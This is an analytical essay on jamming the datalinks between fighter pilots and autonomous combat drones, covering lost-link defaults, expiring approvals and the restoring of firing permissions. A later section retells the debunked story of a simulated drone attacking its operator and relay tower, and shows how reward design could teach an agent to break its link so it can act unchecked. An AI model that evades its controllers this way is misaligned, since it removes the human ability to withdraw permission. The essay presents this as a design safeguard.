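In December 2020 the Air Force tried to connect the datalinks of an F-22 and an F-35 through an XQ-58 Valkyrie drone. The Valkyrie flew over Arizona with equipment called gatewayONE, which was supposed to translate messages between the two fighters while keeping those messages hard to intercept. Air Force Times' *Here's why the Valkyrie drone couldn't translate between an F-35 and F-22* (2020) reports that the equipment lost its connection soon after take-off, leaving nine of the 18 test objectives incomplete. The official account, Edwards Air Force Base's *gatewayONE and attritableONE test moves Joint Force one step closer to IoT.mil*, also attributes the failure to that equipment. Neither account suggests that jamming caused the failure, or that the Valkyrie's own controllers lost contact with it.

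A relay can carry messages around a mountain or past the horizon, and it shortens each link, which helps against jamming. But every relay is another aircraft that has to be in the right place and transmit, and losing one may cut the connection.

Relaying commands through a satellite removes most of the limits that the positions of the pilot and drone place on the link. In a test announced on 27 May 2026, a pilot sitting in an F-35 on the ground directed an MQ-20 in flight. The test took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to Singsit (2026), in *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*. The pilot chose commands on a tablet, a satellite in low earth orbit passed them to the drone, and the drone's mission software carried them out. The pilot ordered tactical manoeuvres and waypoint changes, according to General Atomics' release on the test.

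The drone sent the F-35 its responses and its location, altitude and velocity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. It also sent tracks of other aircraft that it had picked up through ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Chinese fighters on a combat mission would not broadcast theirs. The commands General Atomics lists do not include firing a weapon.

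The test shows that a pilot in an F-35 cockpit can control a drone beyond the horizon. Because the F-35 was parked, the test did not show whether it could keep an antenna pointed at a satellite during a hard turn. Neither the company nor the magazine mentions jamming. An earlier exercise, on 24 February, was closer to operational conditions because the MQ-20 used the same kind of satellite link as part of a large force, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026).

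The satellites belong to a "proliferated" network of many small satellites in low orbits. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming with MQ-20 Avenger* explains that spreading traffic across them is meant to keep communications working under jamming. If an enemy jams one satellite, the drone may be able to use another. The antenna on top of the drone also points up, away from jammers on the ground. But the signal must travel perhaps 1,000 kilometres or more, so it arrives faint, and a jammer in the satellite's field of view can attack the satellite's receiver.

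Anduril called the FQ-44's missile shot in July 2026 a "beyond-line-of-sight strike". The phrase may mean that the operator's commands went by satellite, or it could refer to the distance to the target. If the commands did go by satellite, the Air Force has moved away from Kendall's condition for armed drones, at least in testing.

### Jamming as a ratio

Whether jamming works depends on how strong it is at the receiver compared with the wanted signal. Engineers express this as the jam-to-signal ratio, or J/S, in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so at 20 dB the jamming is a hundred times stronger than the signal, and at 30 dB it is a thousand times stronger.

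Radio power spreads out as it travels and weakens with the square of the distance. The lecture slides in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* use this rule to compare the power that reaches a receiver from a friendly radio with the power that reaches it from a jammer. The slides treat the receiving antenna as equally sensitive to both. With a further term for antennas that favour one direction, and everything in decibels, the comparison becomes:

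J/S = (Pj − Ps) + 20 × log10(Ds ÷ Dj) + (Gj − Gs)

Pj and Ps are the radiated powers of the jammer and the friendly transmitter, including any focusing by their antennas. Dj and Ds are the distances from the receiver to the jammer and to the friendly transmitter. Gj and Gs measure how well the receiving antenna picks up signals from the direction of the jammer and from that of the friendly transmitter.

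As an illustration, suppose an F-22 radiates 200 watts to send an approval to a CCA 100 kilometres ahead. A Chinese jammer 300 kilometres from the CCA has an effective radiated power of one megawatt, mostly because its antenna focuses the power towards the drone. The CCA's receiver can still read messages when the jamming is 100 times stronger than the signal, or 20 dB. One of the Academy's classroom examples uses a less capable receiver, which works until the jamming is about 17 times stronger, or 12 dB.

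One megawatt is 5,000 times 200 watts, or 37 dB more. The jammer is three times as far from the CCA as the F-22 is, which subtracts 9.5 dB. If the receiving antenna works equally well in all directions, the last term is zero. The jamming-to-signal ratio is then 27.5 dB, which is 7.5 dB more than the link can tolerate, so the approval does not get through.

The pilot can restore the link by flying closer to the CCA. At about 42 kilometres the ratio falls to 20 dB and messages start to arrive again, an effect known as burn-through. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, calculates the equivalent distance for radios near the ground, where signals weaken faster. In his example, a link holds within 1.9 kilometres when the jammer is 3 kilometres away, 2.5 kilometres when it is 4 kilometres away, and 3.1 kilometres when it is 5 kilometres away. This distance is proportional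 to the jammer's distance, both near the ground and between aircraft. In the F-22's case, the pilot would have to fly within 21 kilometres of the CCA if the jammer came within 150 kilometres of it.

Flying closer to the drone to keep the link undoes much of the reason for sending it ahead. To control a CCA from 42 kilometres away instead of 100, the F-22 has to fly 58 kilometres nearer to the enemy's missiles. Jamming could therefore help Chinese forces even if the pilot never lost her link.

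A small jammer close to the CCA can be as effective as a large one far away. Ten kilowatts at 30 kilometres produces the same jamming-to-signal ratio as one megawatt at 300 kilometres. A fighter or another drone could carry the smaller jammer, though at that distance the CCA might be able to shoot that aircraft down.

Relays can also shorten the distance each transmission has to cover. In this example, one relay halfway between the F-22 and the CCA isn't quite enough, because each 50-kilometre leg would still suffer 21.4 dB of jamming. Two relays, with legs of about 33 kilometres, bring the jamming below 18 dB if all the receivers are about 300 kilometres from the jammer. The formation then needs two more aircraft in position to relay a yes or no.

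### Frequency hopping and narrow beams

Jamming works only on the frequency the receiver is using at that moment. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump between channels together in an order that depends on a shared secret key. If the link uses 100 channels and the jammer spreads its power evenly over them, only a hundredth of the power falls on the channel in use, a reduction of 20 dB. The 20 dB tolerance in the F-22's case could come from hopping alone.

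The jammer can respond by concentrating its power on some of the channels, destroying the parts of each message sent on them. Designers therefore add extra bits to each message so that the receiver can rebuild it if some parts are lost. If too many are lost, the receiver cannot recover the message.

A reactive jammer, a type Warrington includes in his analysis, instead listens for the signal and then transmits on the same channel. It has to work quickly, because its jamming arrives later than the signal it is meant to cover. If the F-22 and CCA are 100 kilometres apart and the jammer is 300 kilometres from both, the route through the jammer is 500 kilometres longer than the direct one, which delays the jamming by at least 1.7 milliseconds. SINCGARS, an American military radio, changes channel 111 times a second, according to the Academy, so it stays on each for nine milliseconds, and the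 jammer could cover more than 80 per cent of that. At these distances, the jamming would always arrive too late against a link that hops 1,000 times a second, and Link 16 hops tens of thousands of times a second.

Another technique, direct-sequence spread spectrum, multiplies the message by a fast secret code, which spreads it thinly over a wide band. The receiver applies the same code, which restores the message and spreads out the jamming. GPS uses this technique.

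Narrow beams improve the last term of the formula. An antenna with a beam 20 degrees wide is about 100 times (20 dB) more sensitive in that direction than one that covers every direction equally. If the CCA points such a beam at the F-22 and the jammer is well outside it, the ratio at 100 kilometres drops from 27.5 to 7.5 dB and the link works again. The link would then work at up to about 420 kilometres.

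To aim a narrow beam, each aircraft has to know where the other one is. At 100 kilometres a 20-degree beam is about 35 kilometres wide, which leaves some margin for error, but a narrower beam leaves less. In a steep turn, the aircraft's own wing can also block the beam. Collins Aerospace has built a link with 5G technology that it says transmits only towards its receivers. According to FlightGlobal, the link can find and follow the other end without GPS. Collins flew the system under the wing of a small jet, which sent video and control data to a fixed receiver on the ground, an easier target to follow than an F-22 in combat.

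### When only one direction fails

The textbook *EW 102* explains that a jammer can attack only a receiver. The pilot's F-22 and the CCA each have one, so an enemy must reach both aircraft with enough power to stop all their messages. Jamming the receiver in the CCA, which is closer to China, can block the pilot's orders, while jamming the one in the F-22 can block the CCA's reports and requests to fire.

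Suppose both aircraft have narrow-beam antennas and the jammer lies straight ahead, beyond the CCA. The CCA's antenna points back at the F-22, away from the jammer, but the F-22's antenna points forward at both the CCA and the jammer. The F-22 is 100 kilometres farther from the jammer, which weakens the jamming it receives by only 2.5 dB, while the CCA's antenna gives the CCA a 20 dB advantage. The table applies the formula to this case and the earlier ones, always with a 200-watt link, a one-megawatt jammer and a tolerance of 20 dB.

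| Receiver | Distance to other aircraft | Distance to jammer | Antenna advantage | J/S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, all-round antenna | 100 km | 300 km | None | 27.5 dB | Fails |
| CCA, all-round antenna | 42 km | 300 km | None | 20 dB | Just holds |
| CCA, beam pointing back at the F-22 | 100 km | 300 km | 20 dB | 7.5 dB | Holds |
| F-22, beam pointing forward at the CCA | 100 km | 400 km | None, as the jammer is in the beam | 25 dB | Fails |

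In the last two rows, the pilot's orders reach the drone but the drone's reports do not reach her. The reverse could happen if a Chinese jamming aircraft flew behind the F-22, because the drone's antenna would then point towards the jammer.

A link counts as lost when messages no longer pass both ways, so losing either direction is enough, but what the pilot can still do depends on which direction fails. If only the CCA's reports get through, she can watch it prepare to attack a friendly aircraft but can't stop it. If only her orders get through, she can still forbid a shot or cancel an earlier permission, but without an acknowledgement she can't be sure the CCA has obeyed. She can also approve attacks, but without current information from the CCA about what it would be attacking.

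The CCA's software cannot immediately tell whether the link is jammed or the pilot isn't sending anything. A common solution is for each side to send a short signal at regular intervals and for the other to declare the link lost after missing several in a row. If the CCA waits only two seconds, it could declare the link lost when a banked wing briefly blocks the signal, but if it waits a minute, it may keep acting on an authorization that the pilot has been trying to withdraw.

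### Approval without the evidence

A jammed link usually slows down before it stops. Sending each bit for ten times as long gives the receiver ten times as much energy per bit, which adds about 10 dB of jamming tolerance. The F-22's receiver in the last row of the table is 5 dB short, so the CCA could restore its reports by sending data at less than a third of the normal rate.

Slow links are good enough for orders. An approval might need 100 bits: 16 to identify the track, 20 for time limits, and 64 for a code proving that it came from the pilot. At one kilobit a second, far slower than an old telephone modem, sending it takes a tenth of a second. The F-22 pilot who controlled an FQ-44 in October 2026 sent "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*), which also fit into very short messages.

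At one kilobit per second, a one-megabit sensor image takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to send. In that time, an enemy fighter at 500 knots flies almost 140 nautical miles. A pilot may therefore be able to approve a shot over a link that is too slow for her to see what the drone has found.

She would probably receive a summary. A 1,000-bit message, which takes one second to send, could give the track's position, the suggested aircraft type, the software's confidence in it and a short list of the evidence. The drone could also send a cropped image of 64 by 64 pixels around the target, which would take about 33 seconds uncompressed, or three seconds if the software can compress it tenfold. At long range, though, an enemy fighter may fill only a few pixels, so the image would not tell her much.

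Unless an AWACS or the pilot's own radar is tracking the same aircraft, she is approving the software's conclusion. The Air Force could still accurately say that a human had authorized the shot, and its July 2026 promise does not specify what the operator must see before approving one. A rule could set the minimum evidence for each approval, but under heavy jamming it would also prevent some shots that the pilot could otherwise approve.

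### Losing the pilot without a jammer

Pilots may cut the link themselves, because an enemy can detect a transmission and, with two or more receivers, locate its source. An F-22 that transmits constantly loses some of the benefit of being hard to see on radar. Narrow beams reduce the risk of detection. If a Chinese receiver could detect the F-22 from 400 kilometres inside the beam, it would have to come within 40 kilometres to detect a signal 20 dB weaker outside it.

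The CCA has the same problem, and it usually has more to send. It can search without revealing itself. In the February 2026 exercise, the MQ-20 estimated distances using only an infrared sensor, which does not transmit. But it has to transmit to report what it finds. A commander could limit it to a short burst every five minutes. Between bursts, a CCA flying at 500 knots would cover about 42 nautical miles. The pilot would not know whether it had met anyone, so although she could still order it to hold fire, she would have no particular reason to.

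One missile can destroy the fighter and leave every CCA its pilot directs without a controller, even though the CCAs' radios still work. A second pilot can take over only if her aircraft has a compatible link and the right encryption keys, and if the CCAs' software accepts her as the new controller. The F-35 test suggests that the replacement could be someone on the ground, hundreds or thousands of miles away, though that person would have to learn the state of the fight in seconds.

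An enemy could also try to impersonate the pilot, which is called spoofing. A forged "cease fire" would stop the drones from firing, and a forged approval could turn them on a friendly aircraft. A 64-bit authentication code has about 18 billion billion possible values, so guessing it is impractical. A recording of a genuine approval would carry a valid code, however, so each message also needs a time or serial number that lets the drone reject repeats. The more serious danger is that the enemy captures the secret keys used to produce the codes. The Air Force expects to lose CCAs over or near enemy territory, and the enemy could recover the keys from a wreck unless the drone erased them first.

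*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) recommends encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, on the grounds that China could store intercepted messages now and decode them later. Delayed decoding would matter for plans and tactics that stay in use for years, but much less for an approval that expires in two minutes.

They also describe an attack that leaves the link intact. They write that Chinese strategists aim to "hide the real and inject the false". If a Chinese jammer fed the drone's radar a false echo, the CCA would report a fighter that did not exist, and the report would arrive with a valid code over a clear link. The pilot might then approve a missile shot at a nonexistent target, or at a friendly aircraft that the jamming had disguised. Encryption does not prevent this, because the false data enters through the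 radar before the drone encrypts its report.

### What China could bring to bear

In April 2023 Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said planners should assume that "in places, our communications are going to break and fail" (Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*). The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on the Chinese military support this in general terms. They have described Chinese electronic warfare units regularly practising jamming communications, radars and satellite navigation.

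China has aircraft that can jam datalinks. The J-16D, a two-seat fighter adapted for electronic warfare and shown at the Zhuhai air show in 2021, can fly with other fighters and jam from close range. Versions of the Y-8 and Y-9 transport aircraft have room for larger equipment and would probably stay farther back. In January 2022, Taiwan's defence ministry reported J-16Ds near the island, along with Y-9s equipped to jam communications.

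The Pentagon has also reported jamming equipment on China's artificial islands in the Spratly group, in the South China Sea. Jammers there are too far away to directly jam a CCA over the Taiwan Strait. Fiery Cross Reef, one of the largest of the islands, is around 1,800 kilometres from the middle of the strait, and the horizon limits a jammer on a 10-metre mast to a range of about 460 kilometres against an aircraft at 12,000 metres. The jammers could still interfere with aircraft crossing the South China Sea, or with satellites passing above it.

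A jammer on a 10-metre mast on the Chinese coast opposite Taiwan could reach a high-flying CCA up to 460 kilometres away, a range that covers the strait, the island and some of the sea to the east. If the CCA descended to 300 metres, the jammer could not reach it beyond about 85 kilometres, while an F-22 high above could still contact it. At that height, though, the CCA would burn more fuel and its radar would cover less sky. A jamming aircraft at 9,000 metres would also have a direct path to it from 460 kilometres away.

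American forces may also be slow to adapt when China changes its methods. Hayhurst and colleagues write that updating electronic warfare systems against new threats could take months, which is too slow given how quickly Chinese equipment now advances. They suggest stationing specialists near the front to load updates directly into CCAs on the ground, so the new data does not have to cross a vulnerable datalink.

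Public sources do not give the power of China's jammers, how many it could put around Taiwan, which frequencies they cover, or whether they can find a narrow beam. The Air Force has not published the power of the CCA's radio or how much jamming its receiver tolerates. In the worked case, the control range depends heavily on the jammer's power. If the jammer 300 kilometres away radiated 100 kilowatts instead of a megawatt, an F-22 with the same ordinary antenna could control its CCA from about 134 kilometres. If it radiated ten megawatts, the pilot would have to come within 13 kilometres.

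## What the aircraft can do once the link is cut

If jamming cuts the link between a CCA and the pilot's F-22, an AWACS crew or an operator using a satellite may be able to take over, provided the drone's software accepts their orders. Once nobody can reach the drone, it is in lost link and has only its programming and the orders it received earlier.

The software also needs a way to detect that the link is lost. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2023 crash describes the method used by the Reaper, a slower drone that crews fly by remote control. When the Reaper loses the uplink, the stream of commands from the ground, a timer starts. If no signal returns before the timer runs out, the flight computer begins a preset routine. A Reaper at low altitude climbs, flies out on a preset heading and then follows a stored route called the emergency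 mission. A CCA with the same trigger would carry on as normal if only its own reports were failing to reach the pilot, unless the pilot's radio sent it a warning.

### The one default stated in public

The Air Force does not appear to have published a rule for what a CCA does when it loses its link. The only default an official has stated came from Kendall, who told journalists in 2024 that the drone would return to base. Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024) quotes his reason, that the service would not have aircraft "doing engagements uncontrolled". He also wanted to keep the link working, because sending the drones home "takes them out of the fight".

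Neither the U.S. Air Force release on the July 2026 missile shot nor D'Urso's account of the F-22 flight that October describes any lost-link behaviour.

In 2023, officials treated what a drone should do after losing its link as an open question. Major General Evan Dertien, then commander of the Air Force Test Center, asked whether a drone that unexpectedly lost contact should "automatically return to base" or "posture itself to reestablish the connection", according to DefenseScoop. He was discussing experimental drones flying over the United States, where safety came first, so an answer that suited his tests might not suit a war. At the same event, Major General Heather Pringle said the software had to be "predictive" about what it would do when communications failed, apparently meaning that crews should be able to predict its behavior.

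### Six possible responses

Dertien named two options, and there are at least four more. The table lists all six by the authority they assume, from least to most.

| Response | What the CCA must have permission to do | What the mission loses | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | Fly a stored route | The drone, its sensors and its missiles, perhaps for the whole flight | Removes a CCA without firing |
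| Move to regain contact | Leave its post and approach a controller | Several minutes, and some of its lead over the F-22 | Pushes the CCA back, and may learn where the pilot is |
| Continue with unarmed tasks | Sense, act as a decoy or jam | The missiles | Faces fewer missiles |
| Finish an approved shot | Fire at a target that a pilot selected | Little, while the CCA can still track the target | Protects only targets that nobody has approved yet |
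| Defend itself or its fighter | Fire at an attacker that nobody selected | The chance to fire first | Can move freely until it attacks |
| Attack under an advance authorization | Choose targets within set limits | A human check on each target | Little from jamming, more from deception |

Returning to base after losing the link could take a CCA out of the fight for much longer than the jamming lasts. A CCA in the middle of the Taiwan Strait is about 50 minutes from northern Luzon at 480 knots. If its software required it to complete the trip even if the link returned, two minutes of jamming could deprive the formation of that aircraft's missiles for the rest of the battle. One powerful jammer could do this to several CCAs at once. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American airpower think tank, reports that even temporary losses of sensor feeds caused hesitation and delay in Ukraine and Syria,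 and a strict return rule would also end the CCA's sortie.

A CCA may also have to navigate without GPS, which Russian units degraded along with datalinks in Ukraine, according to the Mitchell Institute. It can estimate its position from its own movements, but even a good system drifts by around a nautical mile an hour. That estimate is accurate enough to reach Luzon but not to land on a runway. The aircraft must approach by a route that friendly air defence crews expect, because nobody can tell them by datalink what it is doing.

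Moving to regain contact sacrifices much less. Suppose an F-22 is 100 kilometres behind its CCA, a one-megawatt jammer is 300 kilometres beyond the CCA, and the antennas are ordinary. If the F-22 holds its position and the CCA flies back towards it at 300 metres a second, the link returns after about 50 kilometres, or just under three minutes. But the CCA loses the link again if it goes back to its old post, so the jammer has in effect halved how far ahead of the F-22 it can operate with a link.

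A CCA that goes looking for its pilot could hit another aircraft. Marines who experiment with drone wingmen still find it hard to keep them from hitting crewed aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don't Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*. Officers at the symposium that Cantwell describes wanted every CCA in a large formation to stay in its assigned block of airspace and keep its distance from other aircraft. A search for the pilot would break that rule if it took the drone out of its block, unless planners had reserved a path for it. The drone could also lead Chinese fighters to an F-22 that they had not found. If the pilot is dead or has left, the CCA needs a time limit after which it goes home or looks for another controller.

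A CCA could instead stay and work without firing. The Marines have focused their XQ-58 drones on electronic warfare alongside F-35s, and jamming an enemy radar does not require a pilot to respond every few seconds. The Department of Defense directive also makes this legally easier, because autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment need no senior review. The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

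A CCA's sensors are less useful when it cannot report what it sees, but it can store the data and send it later. It is useful as a decoy as long as Chinese pilots cannot tell whether it may shoot. If they learned that a jammed CCA never fires, they could ignore it. The Air Force therefore has a reason to keep the CCA's wartime default secret, although secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the promise about human control.

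The last three responses involve firing. If a missile is already in flight when the link fails, the CCA should clearly keep guiding it. If the pilot has approved a shot but the missile is still on board, the approval remains valid under Pentagon policy as long as the CCA keeps track of the target. But Kendall's objection to uncontrolled engagements and the July promise that a human keeps control "at all times" could both be read to forbid such a shot.

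A jammed CCA needs little authority to defend itself by turning away from a missile or releasing decoys, because neither harms anyone. Firing back needs more, because the drone carries no crew and the shot would protect only equipment. The drone could also mistake its own pilot's aircraft for an enemy, since an F-22 flying towards its CCA to overcome the jamming would be closing fast and hard to identify on radar. The F-22's transponder reply might reach the drone, unless the enemy was jamming that too.

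Defending the F-22 is easier to justify because a pilot's life is at stake. But the CCA needs her current location, and after a minute without contact she may be 18 kilometres from her last reported position. The CCA could easily misidentify which aircraft an incoming missile is aimed at.

Attacking under an advance authorization preserves the most firepower. Supporters can cite the military tradition of mission command, in which subordinates who lose contact use their initiative to carry out the commander's intent. CSIS argues that programmers will have to build mission command into the CCA's algorithms. A human wingman without a radio can also notice when the situation has changed so much that the plan no longer makes sense. Whether advance permission would count as human authorization for a CCA's attack is a separate question from whether the approach would work.

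### When an approval expires

Suppose a pilot approves a shot at one enemy fighter flying at 300 metres a second, or about 580 knots. The CCA receives the approval, and then the link drops. Before the CCA can fire, its radar loses the target, perhaps because the fighter has turned side-on, which can hide it from a radar that detects aircraft by their movement towards or away from it. A track appears 25 seconds later, and the software has to determine whether the approval still applies.

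By then the fighter could be anywhere within 7.5 kilometres of its last position. The table shows how many other aircraft would be inside that circle on average as it widens over time, if 40 of them were spread evenly over a square 200 kilometres on each side.

| Time since the CCA lost the target | Farthest distance | Area of the circle | Other aircraft inside, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 km | 28 km² | 0.03 |
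| 25 seconds | 7.5 km | 177 km² | 0.18 |
| 1 minute | 18 km | 1,018 km² | 1.0 |
| 2 minutes | 36 km | 4,072 km² | 4.1 |

After 25 seconds, there is about a one-in-six chance that at least one other aircraft is inside the circle. The circle is slightly too large, because a fighter at this speed needs about 20 seconds to reverse course in a 5 g turn and so cannot be 7.5 kilometres behind its last position. But aircraft are not spread evenly. A wingman two kilometres to one side is inside the circle after seven seconds, and an American fighter chasing the same target may also be inside it.

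The same arithmetic can set a time limit:

t = √(N ÷ (π × ρ)) ÷ v

Here t is the longest gap allowed, ρ is the number of other aircraft per square kilometre, v is the target's speed in kilometres a second, and N is the average number of other aircraft that a commander will accept inside the circle. If N is 0.05, the limit is 13 seconds with 40 other aircraft in the area and 42 seconds with four. The track that appears after 25 seconds is therefore in time only with four.

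This is an illustration, and the Air Force has not published any such limit. Such a limit would be hard to apply under jamming because the CCA's count of other aircraft comes partly from the datalink and is out of date once the link fails. If four F-35s enter the area a minute later, nobody can tell the CCA. A cautious designer would assume more traffic than the last report showed, which shortens the limit.

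Position and speed can rule out a match more easily than prove one. If the new track is 20 kilometres away after 25 seconds, it can't be the same fighter, because a J-20 can't fly at 800 metres a second. But a track six kilometres away could be the same fighter or its wingman. A radar signature typical of a J-20 would confirm the type of aircraft but not that it is the one the pilot chose.

The best evidence would be an unbroken track, which the CCA would have if its infrared sensor followed the fighter while its radar could not. A second CCA might also have kept the fighter in view. In 2023 Major General Scott Jobe of Air Combat Command described drones working together directly, "CCA to CCA", and two drones close together may be able to exchange messages even when neither can reach the pilot.

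Without evidence that the new track is the aircraft the pilot approved, the approval should lapse. This seems overcautious when a second J-20 may well be an enemy too, but the pilot approved an attack on one aircraft, using information about that aircraft. If the software accepts any similar aircraft as a substitute, it has turned her approval of a track into permission to attack a class. The directive also supports letting the approval lapse, because it requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to stop or obtain new input, and with the link down the CCA can only stop. It can still follow the new track and be ready to report it.

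Wrongly firing is also a worse mistake for a CCA than wrongly holding fire. It may kill an American pilot or hit an airliner, while wrongly holding fire loses the formation a shot and perhaps the drone.

### What should come back with the signal

When the link returns, the software has to determine which permissions to restore. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions that a weapon's software may take without new human input. He argues that this set should shrink at once when the evidence supporting it fails, and grow back only slowly. One good position fix or a few seconds of clear signal should not restore everything.

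Oktenli warns that if a signal hovers around the minimum quality, a simple rule would switch permissions on and off repeatedly, which he calls "permission flapping". Thermostats avoid the same problem by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Before restoring a weapon's permissions, he would require the good signal to last, a second independent source to confirm it, or an operator to give new input. The requirement would vary because a system defending against a mass attack cannot wait as long as a weapon used near civilians.

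An enemy could also exploit a CCA that regains its full permissions as soon as the link returns. If a jammer stopped for two seconds in every thirty, the enemy would control when the CCA could fire. The enemy could present a decoy during the gap, or let the CCA act on an outdated picture of the battle. Pausing also uses less energy than transmitting continuously and makes the jammer harder to locate.

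Oktenli would tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the software version or the drone's estimate of its own position changed before the shot, the permission would no longer apply. In the example of the 25-second gap, the pilot's approval would not become valid again when the link returned, because it applied to a track that had ended.

The CCA could still be useful under intermittent jamming. A rule could require, say, 30 seconds of steady contact before restoring any standing permission, but accept a new approval for one target immediately. Even a very slow link can carry a target summary or a pilot's approval during a two-second gap in the jamming. The CCA could report the track in one gap and receive the pilot's answer in the next, but it would have to keep the target in view for the half-minute between them.

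The main objection is that an enemy could create a sanctuary by jamming continuously, since the CCA would never regain permission to fire. Oktenli replies that leaving permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes that designers give each weapon a "degraded-mode floor", a set of useful tasks, such as navigating, sensing or relaying data, that it can still perform when it may no longer attack.

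His reply is convincing when the enemy has degraded the weapon's sensors, but weaker when only the datalink has failed and the CCA's own radar is working well. The drone may then have excellent evidence about its target and lack only a human's consent. Holding fire gives the enemy an advantage that a guaranteed minimum of unarmed tasks only partly offsets, so the argument for it has to rest on the value of the human decision.

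Testers can check the recovery rule. According to Oktenli, the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 already directs operational tests of autonomous systems to include electronic attack and to explore degraded states. He would have testers record which permissions the software holds at each moment of an attack, and whether pulses of jamming can restore any of them too early. For a CCA, this would show whether it could fire during a two-second gap in the jamming without a new message from the pilot.

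### The Reaper at Kanoya

A Reaper from a wing based at Creech in Nevada crashed at Kanoya Air Base in southern Japan in August 2023 because its crew regained control before they were ready.

| Time after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The Reaper lands normally, and the pilot moves the throttle to idle |
| 3 seconds | The uplink fails, and the aircraft sets full power to take off again |
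| 12 seconds | The Reaper leaves the ground |
| 18 seconds | The uplink returns, and the engine follows the pilot's throttle back to idle |
| 22 seconds | The Reaper stalls and begins to descend |
| 29 seconds | The pilot selects full throttle and pitches the nose up steeply, which worsens the stall |
| 33 seconds | The Reaper hits the runway |

The link was out for only 15 seconds, and the lost-link routine worked as designed. But the pilot had set the throttle for landing, and when the link returned, it sent that setting to the aircraft, which was by then climbing away from the runway. The Air Force lost the $21.5 million aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

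The investigators blamed the crew and the loss of the uplink. Standard practice was to match the throttle to the aircraft's automatic setting or switch off the ground antenna, which would have kept the autopilot in charge. The crew did neither, although they had dealt with link problems daily and had discussed lost link before the flight. The investigators did not list the automatic return of control as a cause. But a design that depends on a crew acting correctly within 15 seconds is fragile, and a pilot in combat would face more distractions.

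The accident involved no jamming. The investigators found a damaged antenna cable, a poorly aligned ground antenna and degraded fibre-optic connections. General Atomics, the Reaper's maker, could not determine why the uplink came back, so its return did not show that anyone had fixed the fault.

The same accident could not happen to a CCA in the same way, because its pilot does not work a throttle. Even on the Reaper, control would not have reverted to the throttle lever if the aircraft had been flying autonomously when the link failed. The equivalent risk for a CCA is an old setting on the pilot's tablet. If she had selected "attack" for an area before the link dropped, and the tablet resent that selection when contact returned, the drone could receive a ten-minute-old decision as a new order. A fresh time stamp would make the problem worse, because the message would look current. The software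 could prevent this by clearing all such selections when the link fails and making the pilot enter them again.

### Why silence must never add permissions

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a well-known story about a simulated drone, but the events in it never happened. In the story, as PolitiFact recounts it, the drone had to destroy missile sites, but a human made the final decision on each. Its training rewarded destroying the sites, so when the operator refused to approve some strikes, it attacked the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

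Newspapers and social media users reported the story as a real test. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the talk, published a correction on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said. The story is not evidence of how any Air Force software behaves, but it illustrates a problem in designing rules.

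Suppose a program in training earns ten points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator refuses permission to attack three of the ten sites. If the program may attack unless it receives a refusal, it earns 70 points with the link working and 100 with the link cut. If it may attack only after an approval, it earns 70 points with the link and nothing without it. Under the first rule, training would favour any behaviour that happened to break the link, even if the program did not understand what the link was for. A CCA agent trained by repeated simulation might learn to fly behind mountains, where orders could not reach it, because those flights scored higher.

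A penalty for attacking the tower would still leave other ways to lose the link, just as the penalty for attacking the operator did in the story. It is more reliable to ensure that the CCA can never do more without a link than with one.

The same rule protects against people who would exploit a lost link. If jamming widened a CCA's permissions, a Chinese commander could jam the link and then lure the drone towards an American fighter or an airliner. An American commander who wanted to avoid approving individual shots could send CCAs where he expected the link to fail, and an overloaded pilot could turn off her transmitter for the same purpose.

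Losing the link makes a permission wider in practice, even if its terms stay the same, because nobody can withdraw it. Suppose a pilot allows a CCA to attack any J-20 in an area for 20 minutes, and after five minutes she learns that friendly F-35s are about to cross it. With a working link, she can cancel the order. Without one, the permission runs for another 15 minutes. Designers could reduce the danger by shortening the time limit when contact is lost, for example to two minutes. The enemy would then gain up to 13 minutes in which that CCA could not attack, and a commander would have to accept that loss before the flight.

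## Whether permission given in advance counts as human authorization

Even if losing the link never adds to a CCA's permissions, a pilot could give it a broad one before the jamming starts, such as 20 minutes to attack any J-20 in a box of sky east of Taiwan. If a J-20 flies in after the link is lost and the CCA shoots it down, a human permitted the shot but no human chose the target. The case for calling this human authorization has three premises:

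1. A human decision to use force need not coincide with the shot.
2. Limits on target type, area and time can keep a decision specific even when nobody yet knows the particular target.
3. Military aircraft over open sea are easier to tell apart than people on land, so software can keep to the limits.

If all three conditions hold, the pilot who set the limits has authorized every shot within them, provided the facts she relied on stay true until the missile launches or somebody can step in when they change. The list leaves out this last requirement.

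### Supporters of advance permission

Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former Air Force lawyer, argued in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons that no such weapon is wholly free of human decisions, because people have to program its limits and send it into a particular battle. He also thought commanders could set a cautious limit in advance on the civilian harm they would accept for each kind of target.

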